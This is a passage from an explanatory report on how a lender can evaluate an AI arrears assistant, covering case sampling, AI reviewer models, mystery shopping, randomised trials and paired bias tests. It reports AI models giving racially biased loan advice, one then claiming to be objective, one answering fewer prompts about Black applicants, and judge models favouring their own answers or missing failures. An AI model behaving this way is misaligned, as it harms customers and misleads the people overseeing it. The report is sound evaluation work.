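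Reviewers also differ in their judgments. Several of the FCA staff who marked the definitions found it hard to score them consistently, even though that was a much simpler task than judging a repayment plan. The lender should have two people independently mark some of the same files to find out how much the result depends on the reviewer.

Suppose reviewers read 300 conversations chosen at random, one per customer, and find no failures. If 1% of all conversations were failures, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The review is good evidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 failures among 100,000 customers. When reviewers find no failures, dividing three by the number of cases read gives this approximate upper limit. To lower it to 0.1%, or 100 customers, they would have to read 3,000 conversations without finding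 a failure.

The limit is much weaker for small groups. If 24 of the 300 customers have told the lender about a vulnerability, finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of almost 12%.

### An AI reviewer that reads every conversation

A second AI system could read all 100,000 conversations. Suppose it flags 80% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. If 1% of the conversations are bad, it flags 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and 1,980 of the 99,000 good ones, so only 29% of the 2,780 flagged conversations are bad.

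If the lender reported the raw share of flagged conversations, it would put the failure rate at 2.8%, nearly three times the true figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the reviewer's error rates from a sample that people have judged too. The lender can then correct the raw figure:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 1%

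When failures are rare, a small error in the false-flag rate has a large effect on the corrected estimate of failures. If the lender's sample gave a rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would be 1,600 instead of 1,000.

It is safer for staff to check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose they read 400 of the 2,780 flagged conversations and find that 115 are bad, then read 1,000 of the other 97,220 and find two. Scaling up gives about 800 bad conversations among those flagged and 190 among the rest, or roughly 1,000 in all, with a 95% range of about 800 to 1,500. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations, because another sample of 1,000 could easily have contained no bad ones, or four.

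If staff had read 1,400 conversations at random without the AI, the range would have been about 550 to 1,700. The AI reviewer therefore improves the estimate somewhat, but its main advantage is finding customers who need help. Staff who read everything it flagged would find about 800 of them, compared with about 14 in the random sample.

The lender has to redo the correction when the assistant changes. Suppose a new version fails 1,500 customers instead of 1,000, but writes so smoothly that the AI reviewer catches only half of the failures. The reviewer flags 750 bad conversations and 1,970 good ones, or 2,720 in total, slightly fewer than before. Using the old error rates, the lender would estimate about 920 failures and report an improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a real example from biology in which the AI judge's verdicts on one model were little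 better than guesses, and several correction methods ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

All these figures also depend on the human verdict being correct. If staff would pass the shop worker's conversation, the AI reviewer is marked correct for passing it too.

### How reliable AI judges are

An "LLM judge" is a language model that assesses another model's output. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time when it compared chat assistants, about as often as people agreed with each other. But a case reviewer has to decide whether a single answer is good enough, and LLM judges are worse at that than at choosing between two answers. They also tend to rate answers higher for being long, or for sounding confident even when the content is wrong.

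In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test for language models, the panel of AI judges agreed only moderately with human annotators. The kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

If the lender's assistant and its AI reviewer use the same model, the reviewer may favour the assistant's answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. To separate bias from quality, the study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. Labelling each answer with the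 model that wrote it reduced the bias slightly.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what looks like self-preference is poor judgement on hard questions. A model that gets a question wrong may also prefer other models' wrong answers. When they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge favoured the substitute nearly as often. When they repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though some bias remained. The models were mostly older than those Ansari and colleagues tested. *CAREBench* also found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family.

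The lender needs to know which explanation is right, because each calls for a different precaution. A reviewer model from another company would help if judges favour their own answers. But if judges struggle with hard cases, that model might fail on the same ones, and the lender would need people to find them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) offers some evidence of such shared errors. It found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A panel of AI judges does not remove a bias they all share. For example, if the assistant and the reviewer both accept the last payslip as proof of income, they will agree about the shop worker even if different companies built them.

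### Mystery shopping

A mystery shopper poses as a customer and records what happens. Unlike someone reading a file, the shopper knows the customer's true circumstances, because the customer is invented. If that customer's hours had just been cut and her last payslip showed £1,500, the shopper would expose the fault in the lender's form at the first attempt. But mystery shopping tests only the situations someone thought to invent, and a visit or chat usually ends long before the six-month result. The lender would also need dummy accounts in arrears and shoppers who can convincingly act frightened of losing their homes.

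The Lending Standards Board's *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025) reports the closest real test of a tool like the arrears assistant. The board, an industry standards body that has since closed, sent 190 mystery shoppers to the webchats of ten banks and lenders. Among shoppers who chatted with a person, 73% felt the firm had noticed signs of financial difficulty, compared with 57% of those who used a chatbot. For signs of vulnerability, the figures were 50% and 31%. Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025) adds that 77% found the human chats helpful, compared with 41% for the chatbots. In one chat, a customer wrote that he had just been made redundant and might struggle to pay, and the chatbot twice failed to understand him.

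The shoppers were unusually comfortable with technology. On a ten-point scale, 70% of them rated their confidence at the top and nobody rated it below five, so real customers probably find these chats harder. But many of the chatbots relied on set menus, and newer systems may understand much more. The results also depend largely on how shoppers felt, so they share some of the problems of satisfaction surveys.

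Human staff can also serve customers badly. For the FCA's *Basic Bank Accounts* (2026), shoppers approached nine large current account providers 298 times, posing as people who had no bank account and urgently needed one. The FCA rated 28% of the conversations good or very good and 34% poor or very poor. In about 15%, staff never mentioned a basic account, even when prompted. In almost 70%, they did not properly acknowledge or respond to signs of vulnerability or a need for extra support. The FCA tested only branches and telephone lines, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the webchat results. But a lender whose assistant misses half the signs of vulnerability would have to run the same test on its staff before concluding that the assistant was worse.

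A single mystery shop can show in detail what good service looks like, but not how often customers get it. Stevens describes one in which a shopper told a bank's in-app chatbot about a mental health problem. The chatbot passed her to an adviser within about a minute. When she said she wasn't comfortable using the phone, the adviser transferred her to a specialist team in the same chat.

Stevens's charity, the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, has also reviewed the online support of ten financial firms against set criteria. The Lending Standards Board's *Financial services sector must improve its online support* (2025) reports that the firms scored an average of 79% for having relevant content and 66% for making it accessible. A firm that only checked that it had a page on mental health would have missed most of the problems, which included jargon, dense text and broken links.

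### Independent tests of AI money guidance

Outsiders can test publicly available AI tools without a firm's cooperation. In September 2025, the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six tools, and had experts mark 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. One question asked how to invest an annual ISA (tax-free savings account) allowance of £25,000, deliberately misstating the £20,000 limit. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure.

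In 2026 Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 personal finance questions. Gemini came first with 68%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity came joint last with 60%. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were right. Perplexity had come first in an earlier test, but its fall to last place is hard to interpret because the questions and some of the marking criteria had changed.

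Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. That is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but even one error shows that this kind of failure can happen. For example, when researchers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist.

Tests with standard questions also leave out differences in how customers ask. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that AI advice led to higher simulated wealth when more financially literate people wrote the prompts. If the lender's staff write the test questions for the arrears assistant, the lender will probably overestimate how well it serves customers who don't know which details matter.

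## Experiments on live customer journeys

Suppose 66% of the lender's customers in arrears had the good outcome in the year before it introduced the arrears assistant, and 70% in the year after. The assistant may have caused the rise, but so could higher wages or the lender turning away riskier borrowers. Dashboards, complaints and case reviews can't separate these causes, because they describe only what happened. The assistant's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same customers without the assistant, or with a different one.

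Each customer gets one service or the other, so the lender cannot observe how customers who dealt with the assistant would have fared with the alternative. It has to estimate this counterfactual from other people, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that those people resemble the assistant's customers.

### Random assignment, holdouts and staggered rollouts

The surest way to make the two groups closely similar is to have the lender's software randomly assign each customer who misses a payment to either the assistant or staff. With thousands of customers in each group, both will contain about the same share of people with unstable hours or rising rents, and of people with troubles the lender has never recorded. If the groups' results at six months differ by more than chance would produce, the service caused the difference.

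This reasoning assumes that the draw was random, which the lender can check by counting the customers in each group. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on 40,708 UK credit cards in which the card company's software put 526 more customers in one group than in the other. A fair draw would produce a gap that large only about once in 110 trials, and the researchers found that the code was not completely random. Adjusting for customers' characteristics did not change the results.

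The lender must also include everyone it assigned in the comparison, even people who ignored the service. If it left out those who never replied, the assistant's rate would rise from 70% to 80%, as in the earlier example, and the assistant would seem to outperform staff who had also achieved 70%.

Because the assistant keeps changing after a trial ends, the lender can keep a holdout group of customers chosen at random to stay on the old service after the launch. According to *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026), online companies often have long-running groups of users who never receive new features. If the lender held out 5% of a year's customers, it could compare 5,000 people with 95,000 and reliably detect a difference of about 1.9 percentage points. But the old service has to stay as good as it was, because if the lender lets its experienced advisers go and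 the held-out customers wait longer for help, the assistant will appear to improve.

In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the assistant eventually, but in a random order. The lender might draw lots to decide which of its 20 regional offices switch in January, April or July, and at each stage compare the offices that have switched with those still waiting. This suits a firm that can't run two services for long. It assumes that the waiting offices carry on as normal, but they may not if advisers who expect to lose their jobs in July start leaving in April. The comparison also ends when the last office switches.

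### When a firm cannot randomise

If the lender has already launched the assistant for some customers, it can use the others to estimate how results would have changed without the assistant. Suppose it introduced the assistant for personal loans but not for car finance. The rate of good outcomes rises from 66% to 70% for personal loans and from 68% to 71% for car finance. Subtracting the car finance rise from the personal loan rise gives an estimated effect of one percentage point.

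Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The lender can check whether they changed by the same amount in earlier years, but this can't confirm that they would have continued to do so. For example, a jump in fuel prices that hurt car owners more than other borrowers would make the assistant look better than it was.

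*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used this method to study an AI tool that suggests replies to support staff at a large software company. The data covered 5,172 staff, of whom 1,636 gained access at different times because licences and training places were limited. Staff with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour, while those who never had it resolved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But the staff who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they got it, and staff also improve with experience. After allowing for both, the study estimated that the tool raised productivity by 15%.

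That estimate assumes that results for all staff would have followed parallel trends without the tool, and that nobody changed how they worked in anticipation of getting it. Several versions of the method gave similar estimates. Chats resolved per hour is mainly a measure of the firm's results, because it rises when staff handle more chats. The share of chats resolved, which is closer to a measure of customer outcomes, increased only slightly, and surveyed customer satisfaction showed no visible difference.

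A firm can also compare customers on either side of a cut-off in its own rules. Suppose the lender sends debts of up to £500 to the assistant and larger ones to staff. Customers who owe £495 and £505 are probably very similar, so a sudden change in results at £500 is good evidence of the difference between the two services. This design, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that customers can't choose their side of it. If the lender also waived fees on debts of up to £500, it couldn't tell which policy had helped. The result also applies only to people who owe about £500, and may be quite different for someone who owes £5,000.

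### How many customers a trial needs

The lender wants to know whether a new version of the assistant raises the rate of good outcomes from 70% to 72%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the two-point rise if it is real. The number of customers it needs in each group, or arm, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) ÷ (0.72 − 0.70)² ≈ 8,100

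The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much results vary from one customer to the next. The two arms together need 16,200 customers, who would take about two months to arrive. The lender then has to wait six months for the last results. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a one-point rise would take four times as many customers, or about 33,000 in each arm.

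Small groups are much harder to study. If 5% of customers have a serious illness, the lender needs 8,100 of them in each arm to detect the same two-point rise, which means 162,000 customers in each arm overall. It has only 100,000 customers in arrears in a year. If it put them all in the trial, each arm would contain 2,500 people with a serious illness, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3.6 points. The lender could run a joint trial with other lenders, but for most small groups it will have to rely more on reading individual cases.

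Even experts tend to overestimate effects, so a trial sized for the effect they expect can be too small. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares behavioural scientists' forecasts with the results of large trials. The scientists expected text messages to raise vaccination rates by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the true figure was 2.1. Detecting the real effect would take more than four times as many people as detecting the one they expected. The lender should plan its trial to detect the smallest difference that would matter to its customers, whatever it expects to find.

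A small trial is especially misleading when a firm wants to show that its AI does no harm. With 1,000 customers in each arm and identical results, the 95% range for the difference would be about four percentage points either way, so 4,000 people a year could be missing out on a good outcome because of the assistant. The lender should decide beforehand how large a fall in good outcomes it would regard as harmful, such as two points, and check that the range excludes it. With 8,100 customers in each arm and identical results, the range would be about 1.4 points either way, which excludes a two-point fall.

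### A better proxy and the same debt

The FCA ran the credit card trial to test a rule it was considering. People who open a card online can usually set up an automatic payment of the full balance, a fixed sum or the minimum the card company will accept. Someone who pays only the minimum on a £1,000 debt at 18.9% interest will take more than 18 years to clear it, compared with about five years at a fixed £25 a month. The company in the trial removed the minimum option from the screen for about half of the customers who opened cards between February and May 2017.

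The new screen cut the share of customers who set up automatic minimum payments from 36.9% to 9.6%. Six months later, 23% fewer customers were paying only the minimum. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues calculate that the new choices would have reduced debt by about 4.5% if customers had changed nothing else. But average debt was £4 higher than the comparison group's £1,963, with a 95% range from £30 lower to £38 higher. This effectively rules out a 4.5% reduction, which would have been about £88.

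Many customers had chosen fixed payments barely above the minimum. Others made fewer extra payments by hand, and some set up no automatic payment, which led to slightly more missed payments. Bank records suggest that a shortage of cash was one reason. These records were available for about 9% of the customers, and half of that group had run their accounts down to almost nothing at some point in the three months before they opened the card.

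This trial measured the customer's own result. The researchers also checked each customer's other cards in credit files, since a customer could have paid off one card by borrowing on another. The trial did not involve AI, but the lender could easily make the same mistake with the arrears assistant. If a new version were more persuasive, the number of customers accepting a repayment plan would rise immediately, but those customers would have no more money than before.

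The researchers chose ten main measures before they analysed the data, and set a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% to limit false alarms from so many tests. Missed payments after six months rose by 0.4 percentage points from a base of 3.7%. That rise did not meet the threshold, although it was clear once the researchers combined the data from every month. A firm shouldn't dismiss a possible harm just because the evidence for it misses a strict threshold on a single date.

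### AI and human debt collectors

The experiments closest to the arrears assistant come from a Chinese online lender that used both AI and people to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of caller using a cut-off and a randomised trial.

The company left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers permanently, and gave larger ones to human callers by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues used about a million cases to compare borrowers on either side of the 300-yuan threshold. After 30 days, with later payments discounted, the company had collected 73% of the overdue money just below the threshold and 82% just above it. After a year the gap was still about five percentage points. Borrowers on the two sides had similar credit scores, ages and education, which supports the comparison.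 Debts clustered at exactly 300 yuan, but also at 200 and 400, so this was probably a preference for round numbers.

The randomised trial covered 147,424 larger debts. AI callers handled half of them for the first four days of calls before people took over, and people handled the other half throughout. By the fifth day after the due date, the company had collected 39% of the overdue money in the AI group and 51% in the human-only group. The gap shrank to less than one percentage point by day 30 but never fully closed. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

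Borrowers who first heard from an inexperienced employee also paid less at first, but unlike those first called by AI, they caught up within days. This suggests that a first call from AI is particularly damaging, although the researchers can't be sure, because even the inexperienced employees collected much more than the AI did. The AI callers dated from 2021 and 2022 and followed scripts in an obviously synthetic voice. A current system that can hold a free conversation might do much better.

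The amount of money collected measures the firm's result rather than the customer's. Borrowers who pay sooner avoid late fees and a damaged credit record. But the AI's script told people who couldn't pay to borrow from family and friends, and both kinds of caller sometimes called borrowers' parents or colleagues. A borrower who paid under that pressure may have been worse off than one who didn't. The later missed payments are closer to a customer result, but the lender would also need to know whether borrowers had taken on new debt or fallen behind on rent.

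A firm can also randomise one decision within a journey. In the trial registered as *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, the same human team called borrowers in both groups, and the groups differed only in who decided which of the 7,839 borrowers to call. This trial also measured repayment. The lender could use the assistant in both groups and vary only how it asks about income, which would show whether the way it asks makes a difference.

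### Trials of AI customer service and guidance

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran two large trials in 2024 on its shopping platform Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial in which a random half of 5,940 customer service staff could use an AI tool that drafted a diagnosis and a solution. Chats became 1.1% shorter, and customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points out of five. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, about 38%, did not change. Among the fifth of staff with the best previous ratings, ratings fell and more customers came back.

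*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-day trial of an AI agent that handled standard chats itself while a member of staff supervised. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats, of which about 6% were standard enough for the agent. These chats became 16.8% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. Again, there was no significant change in how many customers came back, this time within seven days.

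A firm that judged by ratings would keep the drafting tool and drop the agent, even though neither had a clear effect on whether customers needed to contact the firm again. Repeat contact is probably the measure in these trials closest to the customer's outcome, but it is still a proxy. Neither trial recorded whether customers eventually got their refunds.

Wang and colleagues also looked at 954 chats in which software had detected a frustrated customer and called in the supervisor. These customers were six percentage points more likely to return than customers in similar chats that staff had handled throughout. This comparison is weaker because customers weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The researchers matched the chats on 12 characteristics, but everyone in the AI group had shown signs of frustration or doubt, and many of the matched customers probably had not.

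Other trials have measured only sales. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer randomly gave 44,614 shoppers either an AI chatbot or an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly assigned visitors to 100 websites to an AI sales agent, another AI model or no agent, and measured revenue and purchases. Higher sales may mean that shoppers found what they wanted, or that the AI talked them into something they didn't need. The comparison also matters. If the lender compared its assistant with no service, it would learn only whether the assistant was better than nothing, not how it compared with the advisers its customers used to have.

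Recent experiments on AI financial guidance have measured choices and opinions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to invest an imaginary pension, then showed each either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios, whether or not the AI gave a reason. AI advice can therefore change what people do, so its quality matters, but the experiment did not involve real savings.

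*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) gave 285 US adults financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. People preferred the expert style, even when no label named the source. The underlying recommendation was always the same, so their preference was not evidence of better advice.

### Objections to testing on customers

Before a trial, the lender doesn't know whether the assistant or its staff will serve customers better, so it isn't knowingly withholding a better service from half of them. Customers who stay with staff get what they would have had anyway. If the lender can afford the assistant for only some customers at first, drawing lots is at least as fair as letting a manager choose.

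That defence no longer works once the lender knows the answer. If its records already show that people whose hours have been cut can't keep up plans based on an old payslip, it couldn't justify a trial that left out the question about working hours for half of them. A holdout group needs an end date for the same reason. If the old service turns out to be worse, the lender should also review the plans of the customers who were kept on it.

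A trial can also expose customers to a worse service, but a launch can expose many more. If a new version lowers the rate of good outcomes by two percentage points, launching it to everyone for a year would deny a good outcome to 2,000 customers, compared with about 160 in a trial with 8,100 people in the new arm. This is a strong argument for testing, but trials still need safeguards. Customers in both arms should be able to reach an adviser and a free debt charity, and someone who isn't responsible for the assistant's success should review the plan.

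The credit card trial went through the FCA's ethics review board and the lenders' own governance. The FCA tested the new screen with consumers beforehand and asked consumer organisations for their views. The lenders reported no complaints about the trial, but this is weak reassurance because customers who saw only one version of the screen had little reason to complain.

Excluding vulnerable customers from the trial protects them from a bad version, but the lender would then launch the assistant without knowing how it affects them. The lender could instead include them after seeing the first results for other customers, and have an adviser approve each of their plans. The trial would then test the assistant together with an adviser, so the lender would have to keep the adviser's approval step after launch or run another trial without it.

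Critics also point out that short trials may miss late harm. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects evidence from technology companies. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But practitioners said that effects were more likely to reverse after changes to the quality of content, to prices, or to games that push players to spend. An arrears assistant is more like these cases, because a repayment plan may cause a default later even if the customer pays the first instalment on time, as the shop worker did.

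A trial's length also affects what it measures. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) explains that asking people to quit social media for one to three weeks measures the effect of a short break, which may be very different from the effect of years of use. The lender should follow both arms for at least the six months in its definition of a good outcome, and preferably check credit files after a year. Alibaba gave its AI tools to all staff the day after each trial ended instead of keeping a holdout group, so it had no comparison group for measuring later effects.

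Finally, customers can affect one another, often because they share staff. In the trial of Alibaba's AI agent, ratings also rose by 0.09 points for chats that the agent didn't handle, apparently because workers had more time for them. If the arrears assistant frees advisers in the same way, the comparison group will get better service than before, and the trial will underestimate the assistant's benefit. If the assistant instead passes its angriest customers to those advisers, the comparison group will get worse service, and the trial will overestimate the benefit.

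The lender could use separate teams of advisers for the two arms, or randomise whole offices or days. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) describes a Mexican trial that assigned loan contracts by branch and day, so everyone at a branch on a given day got the same offer. Randomising in groups limits spillovers but requires more customers, because people at the same branch on the same day tend to have similar results. With 25 customers in each group and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, a trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many customers as one that randomises them individually.

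Separate teams can't prevent effects between lenders. A customer with three debts may pay one lender a larger instalment by paying someone else less. That lender's assistant would then appear to succeed in a trial, but the gain would disappear if all three lenders used an assistant. Measuring the customer's total debt and priority bills would expose much of this problem.

### Stopping rules

The FCA also ran its credit card trial with a second lender, which withdrew after one week because the new screen had changed customers' choices so much. By then only 1,531 cards were in the trial, too few to show whether debt had changed. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues write that they would not have started with this lender if they had known it would withdraw early. To avoid this, a firm should agree in advance what would end the trial.

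Frequent checks make false positives more likely. If the lender checks the results five times and stops at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test, it has about a 14% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The rules below therefore require stronger evidence to stop early for a benefit than for a harm, because continuing with a bad version costs customers money, while stopping a good one by mistake only causes a delay. A standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce.

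| What the lender checks | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to any customer, daily | The cause is a fault that could affect others | Pauses new plans, then finds and corrects the affected ones |
| Share up to date after two months, monthly | The new version is two standard errors worse | Stops the trial and returns customers to the old version |
| Good outcomes after six months, monthly | The new version is three standard errors better | Stops the trial and gives everyone the new version |
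| Plans accepted, satisfaction and reply times | Never, if these are the only measures to improve | Continues the trial |
| Final results | Every customer has reached six months | Decides by the analysis it chose at the start |

The early proxy can be used to stop the trial for harm but not for benefit, because a version that set tiny early instalments would score very well on it.

These rules protect few people if everyone joins before the first results arrive. If the lender enrolled all 16,200 customers in two months, the last would join just as the first reached the two-month check. Enrolling about 2,000 a month for eight months would be safer. About 6,000 would have joined by the time the first 2,000 had reached the check. The standard error would then be about two points, so the lender could stop for a four-point fall. Once 4,000 customers in each arm had reached the check, it could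 stop for a two-point fall.

If the lender stops early, it should keep following both groups for the full six months. Some customers will already have plans from the new version, and the lender needs to know which of them to help.

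## Testing what would have happened without using live customers

A live trial puts some customers through a version of the arrears assistant that may be worse. Before taking that risk, the lender can test the assistant on altered cases, old records and simulated customers. People call all three counterfactual tests, but "counterfactual" means something different in each. In a paired test, the lender changes one trait in a case and checks whether the decision changes. With old records, the lender estimates how the same customers would have fared under a different rule. Simulated customers don't correspond to real people, so testing on them shows only how a conversation might go.

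### Changing one trait in an otherwise identical case

The lender copies a case, changes the customer's name or race in the copy, and gives both versions to the assistant. Because nothing else differs, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the change. Researchers developed the method by sending employers matching CVs under different names.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and wrote six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and suggested rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with low credit scores, the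 gaps were 13.3 and 0.47 points. On a 30-year loan of $334,000, the average in the data, the higher rate would cost a Black applicant with a low credit score about $35,700 in extra interest.

When the researchers asked the same model whether it would discriminate, it replied that it relied on objective criteria. A lender therefore can't ask the model instead of running the test.

All eight models in the study suggested higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants, although some approved both groups about equally often. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, gave a usable answer to nearly every prompt about a white applicant but to only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Comparing only completed decisions would miss this difference, even though a customer who gets no answer gets worse service.

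A lender would rarely tell its assistant a customer's race, but the assistant would often see her name and address. When Bowen and colleagues used names that most people associate with Black or white Americans instead of stating race, the gaps fell to 1.3 points for approvals and 0.10 points for rates. When the applicant's city was the only clue, the rate gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant. When race was stated, telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling it to comply with fair lending law helped less. If one sentence can change the results that much, the lender should repeat its paired tests whenever it edits the assistant's instructions.

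These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may treat applicants more equally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with names associated with Black or white people. As the title indicates, the decisions were fair but the models' internal workings were biased. If so, passing a test like this is good evidence about the cases tested but weaker evidence about the next version of the model.

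The result also depends on how the lender measures differences. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), another mortgage audit, recorded how often a model's suggested rate differed by race and by how much. The lender needs both measures. If changing the name raises the instalment by £20 for half of the arrears assistant's customers and lowers it by £20 for the other half, the average gap is zero even though the name affected every plan.

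Some differences will be random, because a language model can answer the same message in different ways. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines AI decisions for both this randomness and linguistic profiling, which means treating people differently because of how they write. The lender can separate the two by running unchanged cases twice. If the instalment changes in 4% of identical pairs and in 9% of pairs where one customer writes in broken English, the broken English probably accounts for about five of the nine percentage points.

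Paired tests can also check that a decision changes when it should. The lender could write two versions of the shop worker's case, one of which adds that her employer cut her hours last week. If the assistant set the plan at £150 in both, it would fail the test, and the lender would find the fault before launch. As with mystery shopping, though, someone would first have to think of changing that fact.

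### What a trait has already caused

A paired test changes one trait and keeps the customer's other details the same. Suppose an illness has cut a customer's income by £200 a month and added £100 to her essential spending. She now has £1,300 coming in and spends £1,260, which leaves £40. The lender deletes the mention of illness, keeps the budget the same, and gets the same plan from the assistant. The assistant passes, but without the illness she would have had £340 left each month, and the lender didn't test that budget.

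Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that takes these effects into account. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group, with everything that membership caused changed too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) writes the condition as

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | x, a)

Here Ŷ is the decision, a is the customer's actual group, a′ is the other group and x is everything else on record about her. U stands for background factors that neither her group nor her recorded features caused. To apply the definition, the lender needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what causes what. The lender then estimates U from her record, changes her group, recalculates everything the group affects, and compares the decisions.

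The ill customer has £40 a month to spare, and would have had £340 without her illness. If the assistant sets instalments at three-quarters of spare income, as it did for the shop worker, she pays £30 a month, and would have paid £255 without the illness. The assistant passes the paired test but fails counterfactual fairness. Yet £30 is the right instalment, because she can't pay £255 out of £40. When the lender decides what she can afford, it should take account of what the illness has done to her budget. Counterfactual fairness is more attractive for decisions that add to an earlier disadvantage, such as charging her a higher fee because her income has fallen.

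*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness comes close to demographic parity, or equal shares of favourable decisions for each group. The usual way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to base decisions only on facts that group membership did not cause. If those facts are equally common in both groups, favourable decisions will be too. In the earlier example, if belonging to group B caused its customers' extra need for advisers, an assistant that met the definition this way would have to ignore that need.

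Another objection is that it is unclear what else would differ about the imagined person. If a Black applicant had been white, she might not have grown up in the same town, gone to the same school or inherited the same savings. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that someone must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Two reasonable causal models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision, and no data can fully settle which is right, because nobody has observed the life the applicant would have had.

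These difficulties limit what paired tests can show, but the tests are still useful. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that automated US underwriting systems with no access to applicants' race still approve minority applicants less often. Those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they own. Such a system would pass any paired test that changed only stated race. The lender would then know that the system had not treated race itself as a reason to refuse, but it would need its monitoring of groups to judge whether the remaining gap is acceptable.

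### Estimating a new rule from old records

A paired test measures only the decision, so it can't show whether the decision helped the customer. Old records include results, and the lender can sometimes use them to estimate how customers would have fared under a rule it never applied.

Suppose the lender once offered a payment break, three months without instalments, to 200 customers chosen at random from 1,000, and 150 of the 200 had the good outcome. What would have happened if it had offered the break to all 1,000?

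Let Yᵢ be customer i's result if she gets the offer, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 otherwise. Let Aᵢ be 1 if she got the offer and 0 if she didn't, and let pᵢ be her chance of getting it. The lender wants the average of Yᵢ over all n customers but sees it only for those with Aᵢ = 1. It calculates

estimate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of (Aᵢ × Yᵢ ÷ pᵢ) over all customers

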